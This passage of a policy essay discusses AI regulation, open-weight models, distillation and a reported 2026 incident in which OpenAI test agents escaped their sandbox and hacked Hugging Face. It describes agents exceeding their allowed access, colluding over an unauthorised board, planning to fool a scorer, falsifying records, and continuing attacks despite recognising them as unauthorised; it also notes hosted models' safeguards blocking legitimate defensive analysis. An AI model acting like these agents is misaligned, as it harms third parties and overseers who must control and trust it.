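| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meeting government standards, with a power to block |

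MONITOR comes closest to putting the administration's current practice into law. FRONTIER would leave companies the most freedom. An earlier version covered developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). California's vetoed bill used the same threshold, but strong smaller models could fall below it. FRONTIER added tiers based on how much a company spends on AI, which is harder to get around than a threshold based on the size of a single training run.

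The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before it sold them. This would cover models that only their maker uses, which customer monitoring misses. The regulator could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended harm that their models did to third parties.

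The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the act's other measures would not start for 18 months. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

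## Copying and released model weights

Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable within hours in June because nobody outside the company and its cloud partners had a copy. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026). Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon released those of Ergo on 1 December.

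### What a weights file contains

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights many times, and gets a probability for each possible next word. The program that does this arithmetic is short and free to download, so nearly everything that makes one model better than another is in the weights. If each weight takes one byte, a trillion-weight model such as Large 4 fills one terabyte, which a gigabit connection can download in a little over two hours.

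A file of released weights works on a computer with no internet connection and sends nothing back to its maker. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, points out that the maker therefore permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the safeguards trained into the model. If the maker later finds a problem, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch. CERT had the same difficulty with fixes for ordinary software.

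### How far open models trail hosted ones

The danger from a published model depends on how capable it is. For each open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available hosted model first matched its score on an index of general ability to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release, and Ergo was 175. These lags grow by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so by 3 December they were 93 and 177 days.

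Other estimates differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists findings by a research institute that combines many tests into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an estimate based on the length of tasks that models can complete. AISI and Barry (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) tested only skill at cyberattacks.

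| Source | Published | Ability measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months (Kimi), 6 months (Ergo) |

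These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions or similar ones, which may inflate the scores of models from companies that are trying to catch up. Raschka also notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

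### Distillation

One way to catch up is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers until it responds in much the same way. Copying the solutions is cheap because the stronger model's maker has already paid to find out how to solve the problems. At $25 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a billion tokens of answers would cost $25,000. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use.

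In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly got round American firms' regional restrictions through intermediaries called "transfer stations", and saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies accepted that distillation can be legitimate, but called it the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

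Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to a November 2026 Reuters story, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

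The advisory doesn't settle the matter, and some of its dates conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and Epoch AI dates GPT-5's release to August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5's to September. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Tunguz, an investor, records as launching on 16 July. Because of the June shutdown, the public had been able to use Fable for only about 18 days by then. Moonshot could have distilled Fable late in K3's training, but it can't have built most of K3 that way.

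Distillation has probably shortened the lag, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. Large models learn from trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so a few billion tokens from a rival are a small share, even if the model learns more from each one. A better test would be whether the lag grows once American companies make distillation harder.

The agencies advised those companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing it, whereas Fable's users at least get a notice when a weaker model replies. Distillers are also hard to identify, for much the same reason as robocallers. Distillers' requests arrive through resellers, and the agencies found that some companies automatically switch to another route when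 an operator blocks one. So a company that keeps its own weights secret may still help improve the models that other companies give away.

### Copying software and copying skill

The American government couldn't stop people from copying PGP, Zimmermann's encryption program, which was short enough to print as a book. A trillion weights would fill 200 million pages at 5,000 to a page, but they can be downloaded in an afternoon. Weights are therefore about as easy to copy as PGP, so ease of copying can't explain why a released model might be more dangerous than PGP.

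PGP hides messages, but a thief who used it still needed the skill to break into a bank's computers, or had to pay someone who had it. A capable model can do some of that skilled work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, did expert security work on the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 of computing power for each version it attacked. The need for expertise used to limit how many people could attempt an attack of this kind. A released model weakens that limit, and the attacker does not need an account with anyone to use it.

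Defenders can use the same skill, and so far there is little public evidence of harm. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. Investigators would find it hard to attribute an attack to GLM-5.3, because someone who runs a model privately leaves no record of requests with an operator. But victims would notice a wave of serious attacks whatever tools the attackers used, so Lambert has a point. Still, five weeks is a short trial. Encryption became a routine obstacle to police wiretaps only more than a decade after the government relaxed its export rules.

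### What still limits copying

Anyone can store a large model, but running one takes expensive hardware, because the computer has to hold the weights in fast memory. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Tunguz puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. At one byte per weight, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold a tenth of GLM-5.3 and about a ninetieth of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 would need 15 data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes each. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, running it would cost $45 an hour, which is too much for most hobbyists but affordable for a company or a successful ransomware gang.

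Anyone without such hardware can use a large open model through a hosting company instead. A host can keep logs and refuse customers, as the operator of a hosted model can. The company hosting the Chinese model that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine could have cut them off. But hosts compete on price, and a customer banned by one can try another, as robocallers do with phone carriers. Someone who rents only the chips and installs the model themselves avoids even that check, because the company renting them out doesn't normally see what runs on them.

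These limits weaken with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. If that continues, someone who needs 15 data-centre chips today to reach a given level of skill will need only one consumer graphics card by the end of 2027.

Chips are easier to control than weights because they are physical objects. Vermeer found that effective governance of earlier technologies has mostly concentrated on physical assets. Governments also have tools for things that aren't physical, such as secrecy classifications and patents, but Vermeer considers these often necessary and rarely enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* similarly argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation,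 and that the rules were enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium.

A shortage of chips hasn't kept Chinese AI developers far behind American ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quoted Pukar Hamal, a security executive, who argued that China lacked the chips and data to build a competitive frontier model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since come within about two months of a public American model.

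One reason is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 got about the same score on Epoch's index with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, or one eighty-sixth as many. California's vetoed bill would not have covered Kimi K2.5, because that is about a seventeenth of the bill's threshold.

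### The case for open release

People who download a model can keep their data to themselves. A lawyer who runs Ergo on the firm's own computers doesn't have to worry about an operator storing a client's secrets for 30 days. Users with their own copy also can't be cut off by the maker or a government, as Fable's customers were in June. AISI counts both among the benefits of open weights and adds that some safety research, including its own, requires access to them.

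Open release also lets people build things that a large company has no reason to sell. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open technology and so picks attractive examples, but these are still convincing.

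Competition also lowers prices. In July Tunguz found that the median leading open model cost about 15% less than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less. Attackers benefit from lower prices too. When AISI had models attack a simulated corporate network, a long run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was a weaker attacker.

Outside scrutiny is a weaker argument for open weights than for open source code. Anyone can test a published model without asking its maker and compare it with other models under the same conditions. But the weights don't reveal what the developer trained the model on. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with enough information about its training data to meet the usual definition of open source.

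Open models can also help defenders. According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai argued that small security teams and volunteer programmers should have advanced tools that a few closed companies would otherwise control. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The small teams that Z.ai wants to help are probably better off with the model, but most ransomware victims don't have a security team to use it.

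### Delay the spread, or prepare for it

To address these risks, some people want to keep dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding the models' weights and requiring strong safeguards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, agrees that terrorists might one day use AI to hack a power grid or make a biological weapon. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that permanent control can't work, because the danger comes from a fixed level of ability and the cost of reaching any such level keeps falling.

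Toner compares the falling amount of computing power needed for a given AI capability to a world in which making a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. Chip controls can limit how many organisations can build the most powerful system of the day, because that takes a vast number of advanced chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight graphics cards in a basement.

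Toner's alternative is to treat the time between the first hosted model with a dangerous ability and the first widely available one as an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. Better forecasts lengthen the buffer by letting preparation start sooner, and a modest delay before publishing weights lengthens it by postponing wide availability. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) for adapting to the spread of AI, because controlling it gets harder as more developers enter the field.

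The first real trial came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which had strong abilities of the same kind. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks and let chosen security partners use the model first. The buffer lasted less than five months, and Z.ai's deliberate delay accounted for about two weeks of it.

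Defenders clearly used the time, but finding a flaw protects nobody until the software's maker fixes it and users install the fix. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread among organisations that had been slow to install a fix. In Ament and colleagues' experiment, GLM-5.3 took advantage of a similar delay by working from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Mozilla can shorten that wait without anyone's permission, but a hospital with old equipment may need years to catch up.

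Banning open release would be a stronger form of delay. Washington debated a ban in the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla. An American ban would have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo but not Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on Raschka's index. Encryption export rules had the same weakness once foreign companies sold equivalent products. The government's voluntary reviews of new models don't cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

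Delay is worth more where defences take longer to build. For biological attacks, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. DNA companies could start screening within months, but a universal flu vaccine is likely to take years. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She also warned that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much more capable, which would leave no buffer.

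## AI agents that act on their own

The hackers whose accounts Anthropic closed had decided to attack someone before they asked an AI model for help. Build-then-police suits people like them because they may fear prison, investigators may be able to identify them, and a company or the police may be able to stop them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of the open-model website Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it.

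### Nine days to find the source

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and contained the intrusion earlier that week. It said that autonomous AI agents had carried out the entire attack and that it had told law enforcement. It did not know whose agents they were. Many experts assumed that a foreign government was probing defences, according to Bailey's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026).

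OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's security staff began investigating an alert about odd activity on the company's own network. On 20 July, they found login details that the agents had collected, and they contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those logins after the attack. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

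It took nine days from the start of the break-in to identify the source. That is fast compared with most of the telephone and internet cases, but OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that it had missed earlier chances to stop its agents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
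| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

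The leaders who handled the July repairs either did not know about the messages colleagues had seen in May or did not realize what they meant. OpenAI took about eight weeks, counting from late May, to understand what its agents were doing.

OpenAI released the details in stages. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that its agents had also got into four accounts on other companies' services. The full report came out on 26 August.

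### What the outside reviewers added

OpenAI let three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. The researchers read from a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

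About 1,200 agents, each supposed to be working alone, had used an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The reviewers found that the agents had already worked out how to fake the answers to their test. The reason agents most often gave for joining was to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting the fakes. Early accounts had assumed that the agents were looking for the real answers.

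More than 7% of the transcripts also contained false records that agents had produced on purpose. These were easy to spot, and Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. But investigators rely on agents' records to establish what happened, much as phone companies relied on the caller's number. An agent that could falsify its records well would be far harder to investigate.

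OpenAI limited the review to the events of 7 to 13 July, and the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. The reviewers took no payment and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report noted it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI still had not published the instructions its staff gave the agents. Those instructions would be relevant to judging whether the staff were careless.

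### Similar incidents at other companies

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had accessed or interacted with the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, and the test computers had internet access although the models had been told they had none. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts to find the three cases. It took full responsibility and said it had found no lasting harm. Two of the organisations had not known about the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

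Meta followed on 6 August with a statement that a model had exploited a flaw in an outside company's service, which Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes. Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026) reports that Meta blamed an error by its evaluation partner. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of possible incidents, according to Mills's *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026). That number includes incidents the companies had not yet confirmed, so it is a poor guide to how many outsiders were harmed.

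### Deterring an agent

Nobody can fine or jail an AI agent. An agent may still follow a rule because its developer trained it to, and the July tests give some evidence of how well that works. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a passage in which one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then cited its goal as a reason to continue.

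Anthropic's three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. CyberScoop reported that Opus 4.7 recognised this and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed the signs but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026. The newest, an unreleased test model, stopped.

Anthropic later ran two newer models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at "concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so the result may not apply to real targets.

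Training can therefore provide some of the restraint that fear of punishment provides in people. But the developer decides how much to spend on training and on containing the agents during tests, so the law has to give it a reason to spend enough.

### A break-in that nobody intended

Robert Morris was guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because he meant his worm to get into other people's machines. OpenAI's staff meant their agents to attack a practice target and, as far as anyone has shown, had no idea that the agents would attack Hugging Face. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf. An AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, so the company has committed no crime unless someone on its staff had the necessary intent.

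Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, has tried to get round this with a civil lawsuit against OpenAI. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group sued in a California court on 29 September under the state's unfair competition and computer-access laws. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness means strongly suspecting something and deliberately avoiding finding out. LASST argues that OpenAI switched off safeguards and set its agents tasks that they couldn't solve as intended. It wants a court order against further break-ins rather than damages. OpenAI says the case has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

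The published evidence looks more like carelessness than willful blindness. OpenAI's staff misjudged the danger, but they investigated the June alert and repaired the service in July before they restarted the tests.

### Three ways to hold the developer responsible

Negligence law makes a company pay for harm it could have prevented by taking reasonable care. In 2025, California made negligence claims involving AI easier with a law called AB 316. According to the California State Assembly, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI may no longer argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill's text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence*, also restates the old rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill.

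A victim suing OpenAI for negligence would point to the decision to let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI could reply that no company had seen agents break out before. That reply will be much weaker for the next developer whose agents do, because every developer now knows it can happen.

Negligence claims have other problems. American courts often reject them when the loss is purely financial, as most of Hugging Face's cleanup costs probably were. The evidence of carelessness is in the developer's own files. The victim also has to want to sue, and Hugging Face has been working closely with OpenAI since July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". That may be why the first suit came from an advocacy group.

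Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts already apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and to defective products. Product liability would not fit the July case well, because OpenAI never sold the model that did most of the damage.

The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how many risky tests a developer runs, as well as how carefully it runs them. Suppose a test is worth $3,000 to the developer and, even with every reasonable precaution, has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $5 million of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $5,000. A careful developer would run the test under negligence law, because it would owe nothing for any damage. Under strict liability it would expect to pay $5,000, so it would cancel the test or find a safer way to run it.

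If the test also gives the public $4,000 worth of knowledge about what the model can do, it is worth $7,000 in total. That is more than the damage it risks, but a developer under strict liability would still cancel it. Anthropic made a related point about its own incidents. PBS quotes it as saying that safety testing comes before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". Strict liability could therefore discourage the tests that reveal dangerous abilities.

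I still think strict liability is the better rule for hacking tests, because a developer can usually learn the same thing on computers with no route to the internet. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule for unintended harm would move the law toward strict liability.

Congress could also make it a crime to recklessly run an AI system that breaks into computers. The threat of prison would get executives' attention, and unlike damages it does not depend on how much money the company has. But almost everything the public knows about the July incidents came from the companies. If employees could go to prison for what an internal review found, lawyers would have a strong reason to advise against writing one, let alone publishing it.

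### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has used a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which a company can break without intending to mislead its customers. The agency opened an investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

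Each company received about 50 pages of demands, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but that the agency named only Anthropic. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the inquiry could bring large costs and force changes to its models.

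The marketing documents may matter most. If a company told customers that it kept its models under tight control while its staff knew otherwise, the FTC would have an ordinary deception case. An unfairness claim would be harder, because the agency would have to show substantial injury to consumers, and the victim in July was a company. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of its general rules, but it can obtain an order with penalties for breaking it. The inquiry is therefore more likely to change how these companies behave than to punish them for what happened in July.

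Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other state officials asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

### Rules that begin at release

OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack. The government's voluntary reviews, which companies agreed to before releasing a model to trusted partners, would therefore not have covered it, and neither would a licence required only before selling a model. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was running without the safeguards in the customers' version, so a review of that version could also have missed the problem.

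State reporting laws probably would not have covered the incident either. It likely fell below the thresholds in California, Illinois and New York, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Bailey, of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, reached the same conclusion. California's law, for example, requires a developer to report that it has lost control of a model if someone dies or is hurt as a result. No federal law requires reports on internal models.

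Covino and colleagues propose standard reports on incidents involving internal models, with set contents, recipients and deadlines. They also want the government's voluntary review to begin when a company starts using a model internally. It is hard to decide what counts as an incident. If developers had to report every time an agent tried something out of bounds, officials could receive tens of thousands of reports and struggle to tell which were urgent, as police already do with reports of child abuse images. It might be better to require a report when an agent gets into a computer that its operator had no right to use. That rule would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face and the cases at Anthropic and Meta, while leaving out most failed attempts.

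A company also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Anthropic found its three cases only when it searched its transcripts, so a duty to report would need to come with a duty to monitor. The law could at least require developers to tell the owners of any system their agents enter. Two of the three victims learned of the intrusions only because Anthropic chose to tell them.

Some lawmakers want to ensure that developers can shut a model down. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the break-in. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their models. OpenAI could already have stopped its tests in June, but its staff decided not to. Shutting everything down also took time. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped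 all work involving that family of models, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### Identifying agents

Covino and colleagues also recommend that AI agents carry permanent, verifiable identifiers when they deal with critical infrastructure such as power grids. They do not set out a design, but one could resemble call signing. The company running an agent would give it a digital certificate, which the agent would present when it connected to a website. The website would check the certificate and keep a record. If the agent misbehaved, the website's owner could look up the company and contact it.

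This would help most with agents that go wrong while doing authorised work. It would have helped less in July, when the agents were using other people's login details. An agent using a stolen account can leave out its certificate, and a website can refuse it only if it can tell agents from people. Telephone companies have had the same problem with call signatures, since nearly half of calls still arrive without one.

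Identifiers would also have to be understandable to the people reading them. Hugging Face's evidence contained the name of an internal OpenAI server, but the two companies made the connection only after OpenAI called. To speed this up, Covino and colleagues propose a common format for alerts about agents and an exchange through which AI and cloud companies would work together to detect and disrupt attacks. The exchange could be set up faster than identifiers because it needs cooperation from a limited number of companies rather than every website.

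### How far the old methods still work

Some people will see nothing new in the July incident. Programs have done more than their makers intended since at least the Morris worm, and finding Morris took some luck. In 2026, by contrast, the responsible company identified itself and could afford to pay for the damage. Hugging Face closed the holes, replaced the stolen login details and rebuilt the affected machines, as it might have done after an attack by people. Anthropic's models exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as weak passwords.

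This argument works well for the cases that have come to light. A large company is legally responsible for what its agents do, at least under civil law in California, and publicity has already made OpenAI shut down the model, restrict internet access from the systems where it trains and tests its agents, and delay the release of its next model, Astra. A legislature could fix most of the gaps in the law without creating a new legal category for AI.

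The argument depends on the company coming forward. OpenAI had a reputation to protect, and Hugging Face held matching evidence that would have made silence risky. A small developer abroad might have said nothing. Hugging Face could not have found the source of the attack alone, and it did not know whether the agents ran on a hosted model or on downloaded weights.

### An agent that nobody answers for

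Suppose the attackers had downloaded an open-weight model, removed its safeguards, set an agent to work on rented computers, and then lost control of it or walked away. The model's maker would have no record of the requests. The computers might be rented under a false name, and the person who started the agent might be in a country that won't extradite. AB 316 stops a defendant from blaming the AI, but neither it nor strict liability can help a victim who can't find or reach anyone to sue.

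Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at Anthropic, warn in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices, without needing a rented computer. This would leave "no centralized point to shut off". Even if the authorities found an agent's owner, that would not help them stop it.

The remaining defenses are those used against worms and botnets, such as fixing flaws, cleaning infected machines and persuading internet companies to disconnect them. Companies that rent out computers are the most promising place to stop AI agents while capable models still need expensive chips. But the spammers hosted by McColo recovered within months of losing their host, even though they had to find a new one by hand, and an AI agent that could do this itself could recover faster.

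Defenders would also need their own AI. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with leading hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company studying an attack from someone launching one. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally have taken days. It has advised other companies to choose and test such a model before they are attacked. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models, but such a programme would help in the next attack only if the defender had already joined.
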